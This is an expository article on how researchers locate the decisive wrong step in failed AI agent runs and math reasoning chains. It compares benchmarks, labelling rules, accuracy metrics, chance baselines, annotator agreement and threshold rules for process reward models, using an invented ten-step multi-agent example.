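# Locating the decisive wrong step in long reasoning and agent trajectories

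## What judges are asked when a long run goes wrong

In research on language models, error localization means finding the step where a long chain of reasoning or a long run of actions went wrong. The reasoning may be a model's written solution to a math problem. The actions may be those of an AI agent, a language model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line, repeatedly acting and reading the results until it declares the task finished. Comparing the final result with a known answer or running software tests can show that it is wrong, but not where the error began. Finding that step has usually required a person to read the whole record. Researchers now also ask other models to find it, and since late 2024 they have built a series of tests to measure how well those models do.

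Developers want to know which step went wrong so that they can repair their systems. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, describe the usual cycle, in which developers run the system on a benchmark, work out by hand which part caused each failure, change that part and run the system again. For their data set, Who&When, three experts spent a total of 84 hours on 184 failed logs, nearly half an hour per log. Trainers could use the same information to assign rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model's behaviour shifts toward whatever earns a numerical reward, and an agent that has worked for a hundred steps commonly receives a single reward at the end. A trainer who knew which step was bad could penalise that step and reward the others. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, list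 this use alongside debugging, evaluation and picking the best of several attempts at a task.

### The record and the models that read it

A *trajectory* is the ordered record of a solution or an agent run, and a *step* is one unit of it. Rahman and colleagues write a trajectory as $\tau = (s_1, \dots, s_T)$, where each step $s_t$ holds a thought, an action and the observation that the environment returned. In a written solution, a step is a paragraph. The size of a step is a matter of convention. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems. Some models broke their text into many tiny paragraphs and others into a few long ones, so the researchers had a language model redo the paragraphing before experts looked for errors. For *LongRCA Bench*, a test made of 1,140 failed agent runs, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026)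 kept the events as each agent system had recorded them. They warn that step sizes vary too much for average lengths from different tests to be a fair comparison of difficulty.

A *judge* is a general language model prompted to assess another model's trajectory. It can name a step and explain its choice. A *process reward model* (PRM) is specially trained to score each step, and it typically outputs one number per step. To get an answer from these scores, Zheng and colleagues took the first step that scored below a threshold as the one the PRM had identified as wrong. They chose the threshold that worked best on their grade-school problems and used the same one for the olympiad problems. An *outcome reward model* gives one score or verdict for the whole trajectory, so a threshold cannot pick out a step.

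*Detection* is deciding whether a trajectory contains an error or failed, and *localization* is naming the step where it went wrong. *AgentHallu* (2026) treats these as separate objectives, with a yes or no about the final answer for detection and a step number with an explanation for localization. What a judge can do also depends on what it sees. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests two judges on a customer-support agent. The first sees only the goal and the answer sent to the customer, and reports whether the work was faulty. The second sees every thought, tool call and response, and is told to check them in order against the procedure. It returns the number of the first wrong step and a failure type from a fixed list. The first judge may well detect a failure, but it can't localize it because it doesn't see the steps.

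### An invented run of ten steps

In this invented run, a company asks three agents (a planner, a file reader and an analyst) to find its travel spending in euros for April to June 2025 and enter the figure in its finance system.

| Step | Agent | Action and response | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the reader for the 2025 expense file and the analyst for the April–June total in euros | Sound |
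| 2 | Reader | Opens the file for 2024 | Slip |
| 3 | Reader | Finds the wrong year in the first row and opens the 2025 file instead | Repair |
| 4 | Reader | Passes the rows to the analyst with the note "amounts in euros"; the column heading says US dollars | Error |
| 5 | Analyst | Keeps the rows dated April to June | Sound |
| 6 | Analyst | Adds them up and reports 48,200 euros | Inherited error |
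| 7 | Planner | Repeats the addition, gets 48,200 again and approves | Inherited error |
| 8 | Planner | Enters 48,200 in the finance system as the euro total | Inherited error |
| 9 | Planner | Requests a confirmation; the system returns an error, because the total does not match the ledger | Visible symptom |
| 10 | Planner | Reports 48,200 euros to the company and ends the run | Failure |

At 0.90 euros to the dollar, the right figure was 43,380. Anyone scrolling back from the end notices step 9 first, because it is the only step with an error message. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes this trap, in which a plausible but wrong input sets off error messages and retries, and a model that scores each step separately picks one of the retries. Anyone starting from the top notices step 2 first. Step 2 is wrong, but the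 reader corrected it one step later, and fixing it would not have changed the total. Step 4 is a short, confident note that looks like any other. If the note had specified "US dollars", the analyst would have converted the sum.

Researchers disagree about which step a label should mark in such a case. For the arithmetic below, the label is step 4 and the responsible agent is the reader.

### How testers score an answer

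Take $N$ failed trajectories. For trajectory $i$ let $t_i^*$ be the labelled step, $\hat t_i$ the step that the judge names, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ a marker that equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. *Exact step accuracy* is the share of trajectories for which the judge names the labelled step:

$$\text{Exact} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat t_i = t_i^*]$$

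*Accuracy within $k$ steps* also accepts a near miss, and *mean absolute error* is the average distance between answer and label:

$$\text{Within-}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|\hat t_i - t_i^*| \le k\,\big], \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat t_i - t_i^*|$$

Rahman and colleagues use $k$ values of 1 and 3, *FALAT* (2026) uses every value from 1 to 5, and LongRCA Bench uses 5. LongRCA Bench counts an answer without a usable step number as a miss in both accuracies, so a judge gains nothing by declining to answer. A mean error can cover only the valid answers, because a missing number has no distance from the label.

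For a team of agents there is also *agent accuracy*, with $a_i^*$ for the responsible agent on the label and $\hat a_i$ for the one that the judge names:

$$\text{Agent} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i^*]$$

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues identify the responsible agent as whichever one acted at the predicted step. In LongRCA Bench, the judge names the agent and the step separately, and the agent labelled responsible can differ from the one that acted at the labelled step.

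Three possible answers to the invented run, where the decisive error is at step 4, show how much these measures can differ. If the agent is inferred from the step, a judge that answers step 2 is two steps off but names the right agent, since the reader acted at steps 2, 3 and 4. A judge that answers step 5 is only one step off but blames the analyst, who did nothing wrong there. A judge that answers step 9 is five steps off and blames the planner. Over the three answers, exact step accuracy is zero, accuracy within one step is one third, mean absolute error is 2.67 steps, and agent accuracy is one third. Step 5 is probably the most useful answer for debugging, because a developer who opens the record there will find the faulty note one line up.

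Some tests also contain correct trajectories, for which the right answer is "no error". Zheng and colleagues number the steps from 0 and use −1 for that answer. They compute accuracy on the faulty solutions, $A_f$, where only the exact step counts, and accuracy on the correct ones, $A_c$, and combine the two in their harmonic mean, under the name F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_f\,A_c}{A_f + A_c}$$

A judge with 60% accuracy on faulty solutions and 90% on correct ones gets an F1 of $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72$, slightly below the ordinary average of 75%. The gap widens as the two accuracies move apart. The grade-school subset has 207 faulty and 193 correct solutions, so a model that always answers "no error" is right on 48% of them but has an F1 of zero. The formula is symmetric, so a judge with 90% on faulty solutions and 60% on correct ones also gets 72%, though it would be far better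 at finding the wrong step.

### What guessing would earn

A judge that picks a step at random in a trajectory of $T$ steps is right with probability $1/T$, so its expected accuracy on a whole test is the average of $1/T_i$ over the test's trajectories. Chance is 10% in the invented run, 11.1% for 9 steps and 0.67% for 150 steps. A judge with 20% exact step accuracy is less than twice as accurate as guessing on 9-step solutions, but thirty times as accurate on 150-step runs. The faulty olympiad solutions in ProcessBench average 8.9 steps, and the runs in LongRCA Bench average 156.3.

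The average of $1/T_i$ differs from 1 divided by the average length because short runs weigh heavily in it. Two runs of 5 and 100 steps have an average chance level of 10.5%, while their average length of 52.5 steps would suggest 1.9%. It is therefore better to use the testers' own guessing score than to estimate one from the mean length. *StepFinder* (2026) includes random choice as a baseline to show how large the search is. For Who&When, Zhang and colleagues report guessing scores of 19.06% on logs of at most 10 steps and 4.16% on logs of 5 to 130 steps.

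The looser measures need the same correction. If the label sits in the middle of a 9-step run, every possible answer is within 5 steps of it. In the middle of a 150-step run, a random answer is within 5 steps only 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues left their short logs out of the tolerance results for this reason. When label and guess are both random, the expected distance between them is $(T^2-1)/(3T)$, about a third of the run, or about 3 steps in a run of 9 and 50 in a run of 150. Guessing the agent is easier than guessing the step because a team has few members. In the invented run, a blind guess at the agent is right one time in three, and on LongRCA Bench a rule that always names the most frequently responsible role in each of the five sources reaches 40.3%.

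A fixed rule that ignores the content of a run can beat random choice. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) scores rules that always name the first, the middle or the last step. On 110 failed runs of a retail-service agent, "always the last" is right 96% of the time, so a judge with 90% accuracy there would be six points worse than a rule that reads nothing. Most of those agents had given up without any single action putting the goal out of reach, and the labelling convention marks the point of giving up. On 120 software-engineering runs, none of the fixed rules exceeds 5%. The paper recommends reporting *positional lift*, the judge's accuracy minus that of the best fixed rule, and choosing that rule on one half of the runs and scoring it on the other. This standard is stricter than $1/T$ and needs only the label positions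 and run lengths, which a test's publishers usually release.

### Failed runs only, or correct runs as well

Who&When and LongRCA Bench consist entirely of failed runs. *CatchBench* (2026), which compares the designs of such tests, puts two more in that group: Who&When Pro, with 12,326 runs containing deliberately planted errors, and TRAIL, with 148 agent traces. A judge on these tests can assume that something went wrong and only has to choose among the steps. ProcessBench and Traverse, the benchmark of Rahman and colleagues, also include trajectories without a mistake, so the judge first has to decide whether there is one.

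The same judge can get different scores from the two designs. Suppose it identifies the labelled step in 60% of faulty trajectories and reports no error in 90% of correct ones. A test made only of failed runs gives it 60%, while a test scored as in ProcessBench gives it 72%. A judge that reports an error in every trajectory is not penalized in the first design but scores zero in the second. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports this tendency in the newest judges it tested, which flagged mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs.

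Rahman and colleagues also report an F1, but theirs measures only whether the judge detects that a run contains an error, not whether it finds the wrong step. It is the harmonic mean of *precision* (the share of flagged runs that contain an error) and *recall* (the share of runs with an error that the judge flags). Their terminal-use set has 541 failed and 180 correct runs, so a judge that flags every run has a precision of 75% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 85.7%. The same policy gets 67.5% on their software-engineering set, which has 306 failed and 294 correct runs. Neither figure is comparable to a ProcessBench score, which would be zero for a judge that flags every run.

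Even "correct" has two meanings. In ProcessBench, a trajectory is correct only if no step is wrong, even if it reaches the right answer. A developer using software tests calls a run correct when the tests pass. If the reader in the invented run had written "US dollars" at step 4, the company would have got its 43,380 euros despite the slip at step 2. An outcome reward model should pass that run, while a process reward model should mark down step 2.

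## Which step counts as the decisive one, and how far people agree

The label for the invented ten-step run was step 4, but under the rules of other tests it would be step 2, 7 or 10. A judge that answers "step 4" would therefore be right or wrong depending on which rule the tester follows.

### The rules, applied to the invented run

The simplest target is the *first wrong step*. ProcessBench (Zheng and colleagues) labels the earliest paragraph that contains an error, whether or not the error is later corrected. In the invented run, that is step 2, where the reader opens the file for the wrong year. The rule suits written solutions to math problems, where each paragraph builds on the ones before it. Agents often undo their recent actions, so in their runs the rule also picks up harmless slips.

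Rahman and colleagues also label the first wrong step in Traverse, but they define "wrong" more strictly. A step is an error only if it commits the agent to something (passively reading a file does not count), is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that moment, and sends the task away from any path that could still solve it. Opening the 2024 file commits the reader to nothing and leaves the right file one step away, so the label moves to step 4. Read strictly, the condition about paths would mean that no run with a labelled error could succeed, yet the same paper counts runs that succeed because a later step offset the error. The annotators presumably took the condition to mean that the step goes in the wrong direction, even if the run can still recover.

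For Who&When, Zhang and colleagues define the target through an imagined repair. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$, replace the action with a correct one, keep every step before $t$, adjust the actions after it, and call the resulting run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if the repair turns failure into success, in which case the following product is 1 (otherwise it is 0):

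$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,\big(1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\big)$$

Several mistakes can pass this test, and the label goes to the earliest of them:

$$(i^*,t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t$$

In the invented run, correcting step 4 passes the test and correcting step 2 does not. Putting the right total into step 6, 7 or 8 would also pass, so only the word "earliest" singles out step 4. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for its benchmark, TrajErrBench, which consists of 486 failed runs of tool-using and coding agents.

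Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, instead look for the first failure from which no agent recovers. Their annotators mark every failure in the run, then work backwards from the bad ending to find the earliest one that was never fixed. In the invented run, this procedure skips the planner's and the analyst's inherited errors and selects step 4.

LongRCA Bench, by a different Zhang and colleagues, labels the earliest recorded step that introduces a decisive error still unrepaired when the run ends. Under its rules, if one agent gives a faulty instruction and another carries it out faithfully, the label goes to the instruction. In the invented run, the label would move to step 1 if the planner had told the reader to mark the amounts as euros. If the recipient departs from a sound instruction, the label goes to the recipient's step. A step that only supplies the task can get the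 label only when the task text and the official test explicitly contradict each other. A later check that misses the error never gets the label.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, decide that last case the other way. Their test, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs, and the target is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the explicit duty to check and correct, they treat an earlier mistake as still recoverable and label the step where that agent lets it through. For example, when an agent makes up a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later, they blame the verifier. Under this rule, the decisive step in the invented run would be the planner's approval at step 7, and the planner would be the responsible agent. An annotator who thinks the planner should also have followed up the ledger mismatch at step 9 could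 argue that failure became inevitable only at step 10.

Both positions are defensible, since the LongRCA rule leads a developer to the source of the bad number and the TraceElephant rule leads to the safeguard that should have stopped it. A judge cannot follow both on the same log, so the tester has to tell it which one to use.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks three steps in each of 1,184 failed runs of coding agents on command-line tasks: the *decisive error*, which determined the eventual failure; the *lock-in*, after which the agent never recovered; and the *first observable sign* that something was wrong. In the paper's worked example, these are steps 4, 7 and 14. The distance from decisive error to lock-in is called the fix window (three steps here), and the distance from lock-in to the first sign is called the observability lag (seven steps). If a sign appears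 before lock-in, the agent had a warning but did not use it. Half of the runs had made the decisive error by step 7, had locked in by about step 12 and had shown a sign by about step 16. Labeling the lock-in instead of the decisive error would therefore shift a typical label by several steps, enough to turn many exact matches into misses.

| Target | Where it is used | Label in the invented run | Responsible agent |
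|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong step, repaired or not | ProcessBench | 2 | Reader |
| First wrong step that commits the agent and leads away from a solution | Traverse | 4 | Reader |
| Earliest step whose correction turns failure into success | Who&When, TrajErrBench | 4 | Reader |
| First failure without recovery | AgentRx | 4 | Reader |
| Earliest decisive error unrepaired at the end | LongRCA Bench | 4 | Reader |
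| Earliest point at which failure is inevitable | TraceElephant | 7, arguably 10 | Planner |
| Decisive error, lock-in, first sign | Failure as a Process | 4, 7, 9 | Not part of the label |

Even the last row depends on a judgement call. Lock-in is at step 7 if repeating the addition counts as an attempt to catch the error, and at step 4 otherwise.

### Correcting a step, and what happens next

The Who&When formula doesn't specify what the agents do after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", and Qi and colleagues let the rest of the run unfold correctly. Taken literally, this means the first wrong step is always the decisive one. The task is still solvable before the first mistake, so if that mistake is corrected and every later action is also correct, the run succeeds. The first wrong step therefore always has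 $\Delta = 1$, and there is no earlier mistake to displace it. In the invented run, a perfect team starting over from step 2 would also write "US dollars" at step 4, so the harmless slip with the 2024 file becomes the decisive error.

That can't be what they meant, since they also say that a run may contain mistakes that do not cause its failure. The more natural reading is to change later actions only as far as the correction itself requires. If the reader opens the right file at step 2 and everything else stays the same, the note still has the wrong currency and the run still fails. This reading gives the intended answer here, but it can also give no answer. Suppose the reader had also dropped the rows for June. Fixing only the currency leaves the total wrong, and so does restoring only the rows. No single correction turns the failure into a success, so $\Delta$ is zero everywhere and the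 failed run has no decisive step.

A tester could instead make the correction and let the real agents carry on. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for this in its title. Language models do not act the same way twice, however, so the result is a probability. Write $p_t$ for the chance that the team succeeds after the tester corrects step $t$, and $b_t$ for the chance that it succeeds if it continues from the same point with the original step left in. The effect of the correction is then

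$$\text{effect}(t) = p_t - b_t$$

Suppose the reader writes the wrong currency in six reruns out of ten, and the team succeeds whenever the reader gets it right. A tester who corrects step 2 and reruns the task once therefore has a 40% chance of calling that step decisive. But the team also succeeds 40% of the time without the correction, because the reader notices the year and opens the right file. The effect of correcting step 2 is zero, as it should be. If the team succeeds 90% of the time after a corrected note at step 4 and 10% of the time after the original note, the effect of correcting step 4 is 80 percentage points.

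The effect of correcting a step also depends on the agents that act after it. A more careful planner that investigates ledger mismatches might rescue half of the runs with the faulty note. Then $b_4$ would rise to 50% and the effect of the same correction would fall to 40 points, even though the reader's step is unchanged. A step is therefore decisive only relative to the agents that follow it. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues call lock-in unrecoverable only in the sense that they saw no recovery.

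Rerunning a trace requires a working copy of the environment, which a log alone does not provide. Chen and colleagues include a copy with each of their traces. The people who labelled Who&When and LongRCA Bench judged the effect of a correction by reading.

A careful label can be far from passing the flip test, as a case from LongRCA Bench shows. Agents had to plan a three-day trip to Fort Lauderdale on a $1,200 budget. The lodging agent mistook nightly prices for two-night totals and recorded five properties this way in a single output, which the log splits into steps 73 to 77. The label is step 73, the earliest of the five, but the agents booked the property from step 74, and Zhang and colleagues say the log does not show that one record depended on the other. Correcting step 73 alone would have left the booking at $317 for two nights. The real cost was $634, which exceeded the budget when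 added to the $596 for flights. Zhang and colleagues also note that the official evaluator failed the plan on common-sense checks and did not run its budget test. It is therefore also unclear whether the right price would have made the run succeed.

Rahman and colleagues report that about 43% of the failed runs they studied had no single turning point. Failure built up gradually in these runs, and the researchers excluded them from their analyses of first mistakes. The Who&When annotators had to name one agent and one step for each of their 184 failure logs. Nobody knows how many of those failures were gradual, but the label for any gradual failure reflects the annotator's preference more than a fact about the run.

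### How people made the labels

For Who&When, three experts divided the logs among themselves, so only one expert read each log at first. Each expert named an agent and a step, gave a reason, and marked whether they were sure. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. The three then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, without taking majority votes, and finally each checked another's work. They spent much of the time reconstructing what the agents had seen. If an agent had searched the web, the expert had to open the same pages to find out whether they lacked the information or the agent had overlooked it.

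The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not the prompts and context they received. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 cases and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer cannot reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone. The labels in those cases may rest on guesses about inputs the annotators could not see. In one case, Chen and colleagues reran the original system to recover the missing inputs, and the ambiguity largely disappeared.

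Barke and colleagues included 44 of the Who&When runs in their own test set of 115 and labelled the first failure from which the agents did not recover. In the invented run, this rule picks the same step as the Who&When rule. In the 44 shared runs, their step number matched the Who&When label in only 16, or 36%. They describe one run in which the coordinating agent recovered from the failure labelled in Who&When by passing the job from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. That run became hopeless only later, when an agent made up a file path. The disagreement comes partly from the different rules and partly from the different annotators, and the 44 runs are not enough to tell how much comes from each. A judge that reproduced one set of labels perfectly would score 36% on the other.

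LongRCA Bench is the largest hand-labelled test of identifying both the responsible agent and the decisive step. Twenty-two computer science graduate students labelled it, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each run. They practised on 100 runs and used neutral summaries from a language model to navigate the logs. Of the 1,041 runs in the main phase with complete submissions, 747 had a single annotator. Two experts settled disagreements on the others. A final review dropped 60 of 1,200 runs because the evidence was inadequate or the case remained ambiguous.

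Qi and colleagues had three people label every run in TrajErrBench and kept a label if at least two agreed, which they did for 98.2% of the tool-use runs and 91.9% of the coding runs. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels for their runs, with evidence, and two people then independently reviewed each failed run and settled every label. This made it possible to annotate 63,000 steps, but because both people started from the same draft, some of their agreement may come from it.

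### How far the annotators agreed

| Test | What people labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| TrajErrBench, tool use (29 steps on average) | Decisive step | Fleiss' kappa 0.91 |
| TrajErrBench, coding (120 steps on average) | Decisive step | Fleiss' kappa 0.67 |
| Traverse | Whether the run contains a mistake | Cohen's kappa 0.77 |
| Traverse | First wrong step | Cohen's kappa 0.73 |
| TraceElephant | Responsible agent | Krippendorff's alpha 0.72 |
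| TraceElephant | Decisive step | Krippendorff's alpha 0.64 |
| Failure as a Process | Several labels, drafted by a model | Cohen's kappa 0.78–0.94 |
| LongRCA Bench | Responsible role | 66.1% of pairs identical |
| LongRCA Bench | Root step | 40.3% of pairs identical |

It is tempting to read down the last column and conclude that the LongRCA students did far worse than everyone else. The figures do not support that, because they are on different scales. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

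$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. *Fleiss' kappa* extends this to more than two annotators. *Krippendorff's alpha* also corrects for chance and can give partial credit for near misses, depending on how the researcher defines the distance between labels.

The chance term in kappa depends on where in the run the labels fall. In the retail-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif examined, the labelled step is the last one 96% of the time. Two annotators who each chose the last step that often would agree on about 92% of runs by chance, so if they actually agreed on 96%, kappa would be only about 0.5. The unit of counting also matters. If two people each mark one step in a 150-step run and pick different ones, their agreement per run is zero. Counted per step (is this the decisive one, yes or no?), they agree on 148 of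 150 steps, or 98.7%, but kappa is slightly below zero. Converting a kappa back to a percentage therefore requires both its unit and its chance term.

The comparison within TrajErrBench is safer because the same procedure produced both agreement figures. Agreement falls from 0.91 on the short tool-use runs to 0.67 on the coding runs, which are four times as long. The coding runs also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

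LongRCA Bench gives the most detailed data on how annotators disagree, with 310 pairs of independent labels on 294 runs. The median distance between two labels is only 5 steps, but 38.1% of pairs are more than 20 steps apart. Counting labels within five steps of each other as agreement raises the agreement rate only from 40.3% to 50.3%. Most annotators who disagreed were looking at different mistakes, and agreement on the step depended on whether they blamed the same role. Annotators who named the same role chose exactly the same step 59.0% of the time, compared with 3.8% for those who named different roles, whose labels were a median of 42 steps apart.

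*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that analysts can legitimately disagree about which step caused a failure, because they have different ideas of how the work should have gone. One may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so they locate the failure at different steps. For the paper's test, MP-Bench, three screened experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, with a reason and the action the agent should have taken. They disagreed over which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases, so MP-Bench ranks the steps of each log by the share of experts who marked them.

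In and colleagues conclude that models look bad at this task mainly because the tests accept a single answer. Their data only partly support this. They deliberately gave the experts no guiding rule, so requiring everyone to apply shared rules, such as LongRCA's for faulty instructions and missed checks, would remove some of the variation. Marking every contributing step also leaves more room for disagreement than choosing the worst one. Some disagreement is simply oversight. The LongRCA students chose the same step in 24.7% of pairs during practice and in 40.3% afterwards, while the definition stayed the same and only their way of searching the logs improved. The practice used different runs, so the comparison is imperfect, but getting better at searching logs would hardly reduce legitimate differences of perspective.

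### Planted errors

One way to avoid disagreement is to create the error deliberately. A tester takes a run, replaces a step with a faulty one and records where. Who&When Pro uses this approach, and it scales well. People reviewed only 100 of its 12,326 runs, according to Zhang and colleagues' comparison for LongRCA Bench. All the other resources in that comparison, including Who&When and Failure as a Process, use errors that agents made on their own.

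A planted error has a known position, but it is decisive only if the team would have succeeded without it and made no independent mistake afterwards. A tester can check both conditions by running the task with and without the error, so planting errors works well with the rerun test described above.

Runs with planted errors are less realistic than natural failures. The runs in Who&When Pro average 7.5 steps, against 156.3 in LongRCA Bench, although the two count steps differently. Natural failures also contain many errors. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every local error in 50 naturally failed runs and found 381, or 7.62 per run, with only one critical error in each run. Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in the 44 runs they took from Who&When. A judge looking for one planted error in otherwise sound work doesn't have to separate it from others. Because a planted failure has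 one origin by design, these tests also contain none of the gradual failures that Rahman and colleagues often found. A high score would therefore show that a judge can spot a planted error, but it would be much weaker evidence that the judge can find the decisive one among an agent's own mistakes.

### What an exact score can mean

If people disagree about the label, no judge can reach 100% except by luck, and the LongRCA figures allow an estimate of how much lower the limit is. Imagine that many competent annotators label run $i$, and let $q_i(t)$ be the share who choose step $t$. Two of them, picked at random, agree with probability $A_i$. The best possible judge names the most popular step and matches one random annotator with probability $M_i$:

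$$A_i = \sum_t q_i(t)^2, \qquad M_i = \max_t q_i(t), \qquad M_i^2 \le A_i \le M_i$$

Averaged over runs, the best possible score therefore lies between the average agreement and its square root. With 40.3% agreement, that is between 40% and 63%, so even a judge that knew exactly how people label these runs would match a single person's answer on at most 63% of them. The published labels went through expert review and may be more consistent than a single person's, but Zhang and colleagues warn that their agreement figures do not estimate how accurate the final labels are.

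The best of six methods scored 24% on the full LongRCA Bench using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which looks less hopeless against a limit like that than against 100%. For the 294 runs with several annotators, Zhang and colleagues drew one human label per run at random, scored all six methods against the drawn labels, and repeated this 10,000 times. The best method matched the human label 23.5% of the time on average, while two humans matched each other in 40.3% of pairs drawn from the same runs. Ambiguous labels therefore explain part of the low scores, as In and colleagues maintain, but on these runs the best method also agreed with people much less often than people agreed with each other.

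In the same exercise, the leading method came first on exact accuracy in all 10,000 draws, and the complete ranking of the six methods stayed the same in 98% of them. With a tolerance of five steps, the complete ranking stayed the same in only 72%. Differences between judges on one test can thus be fairly robust even when the labels are noisy. Absolute percentages are much less robust, and comparing them across tests with different rules, such as Who&When and TraceElephant, mixes the judge's skill with the annotators' conventions.

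## Finding the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning

Most disputes about labels shrink when the record is a written solution to a math problem, because everything a reader needs to check a paragraph is in the problem or the paragraphs above it. There are no web pages to reopen, as there were for the Who&When annotators. The reader can redo a sum or test a claimed identity on a number.

Zheng and colleagues give an example from ProcessBench that asks for the whole number $n$ from 0 to 180 for which $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The first two paragraphs of the solution by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, correctly state that cosine repeats every 360 degrees and reduce 568° to 208°. The third paragraph replaces 208° with −28° using the false identity $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ-\theta)$, whose two sides have opposite signs. The fourth paragraph replaces −28° with 28°,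 which is valid because cosine has the same value for an angle and its negative. The correct answer is 152, because $\cos 208^\circ = \cos(360^\circ - 208^\circ)$.

The label goes to the third paragraph. People could disagree about whether the fourth is wrong, since its reasoning is valid but it starts from an inherited incorrect number. Zheng and colleagues avoid this disagreement by asking only for the first error.

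### How a judge answers

The judge receives the problem and the numbered paragraphs, is told to review them one at a time, and returns a paragraph number, or −1 if it finds no error. On the cosine problem, QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, accepted the first two paragraphs and stopped at the one claiming the identity. It tested the identity at 30°, found that $\cos 150^\circ$ and $\cos 30^\circ$ have opposite signs, and correctly returned that paragraph's number.

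Zheng and colleagues had each open model review a solution eight times and used the most common answer. They took one answer each from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini. They attribute the judges' advantage over most PRMs to written reasoning, which lets a judge calculate before giving a verdict, while a PRM has to produce its score immediately.

### How a PRM's scores become a step

To build a PRM, Zheng and colleagues took a language model, removed the part that predicts the next word and put in its place a part that classifies each step as right or wrong at the point where the step ends. Write $r_t$ for the resulting score of step $t$, between 0 (surely wrong) and 1 (surely right). For a threshold $\theta$, the rule for finding the location is then

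$$\hat t = \min\{\,t : r_t < \theta\,\}$$

If no step scores below $\theta$, the answer is "no error".

The choice of threshold can change which step is identified as the first error, even when the PRM scores stay the same. Suppose a six-step solution has its first error at step 3, and the PRM scores the steps 0.96, 0.88, 0.41, 0.62, 0.93 and 0.15. If the first step scoring below the threshold is taken as the first error, a threshold of 0.5 correctly picks step 3. A threshold of 0.9 picks step 2, a sound step that scored slightly lower than step 1. A threshold of 0.3 picks step 6, where the effect of the error shows, and a threshold of 0.1 picks no step.

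Raising the threshold never moves the predicted first error later, so it never reduces false alarms on correct solutions. On faulty solutions, accuracy rises with the threshold at first, then falls as false alarms on earlier steps start to hide the real error. The best threshold depends on how the scores are distributed, which can vary between kinds of problems.

Zheng and colleagues tuned the threshold on grade-school problems for two of their six PRMs, both from Skywork. The other four predict "right" or "wrong" outright, which amounts to a fixed threshold of one half. The larger Skywork model reported no errors in 82.9% of the correct grade-school solutions, but in only 31.9% of the correct olympiad solutions. It correctly located the error in only 17.9% of the faulty olympiad solutions. A threshold tuned on olympiad problems would have reduced the false alarms, though these figures don't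 show that it would have found more of the errors.

Even with a good threshold, the PRM has to get through every sound step before the error without a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a sound step with probability $\varepsilon$ and misses the wrong step with probability $\delta$, and if these mistakes are independent, then

$$\Pr(\hat t = t^*) = (1-\varepsilon)^{\,t^*-1}(1-\delta)$$

With $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and $\delta = 20\%$, the PRM finds an error at step 3 with probability 72%, and one at step 8 with probability 56%. The probability is lower at step 8 because the PRM has more chances to stop too soon, not because the later error is harder to recognise.

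### Placing the drop without a threshold

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose *conditional reward modeling*, which puts the scores to a different use. Their model estimates $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ is where the reasoning goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The chance that the reasoning is still sound after step $t$ is the product of the chances of getting through each step, and the chance that it first went wrong exactly at $t$ is the amount by which this product falls there:

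$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big), \qquad p(t) = h(t)\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\big(1-h(k)\big) = S(t-1) - S(t)$$

If the six invented scores are read as values of $1-h(t)$, the result is:

| Step | Score $1-h(t)$ | Still sound after the step, $S(t)$ | Drop at the step, $p(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.960 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.845 | 0.115 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.346 | 0.498 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.215 | 0.132 |
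| 5 | 0.93 | 0.200 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.170 |

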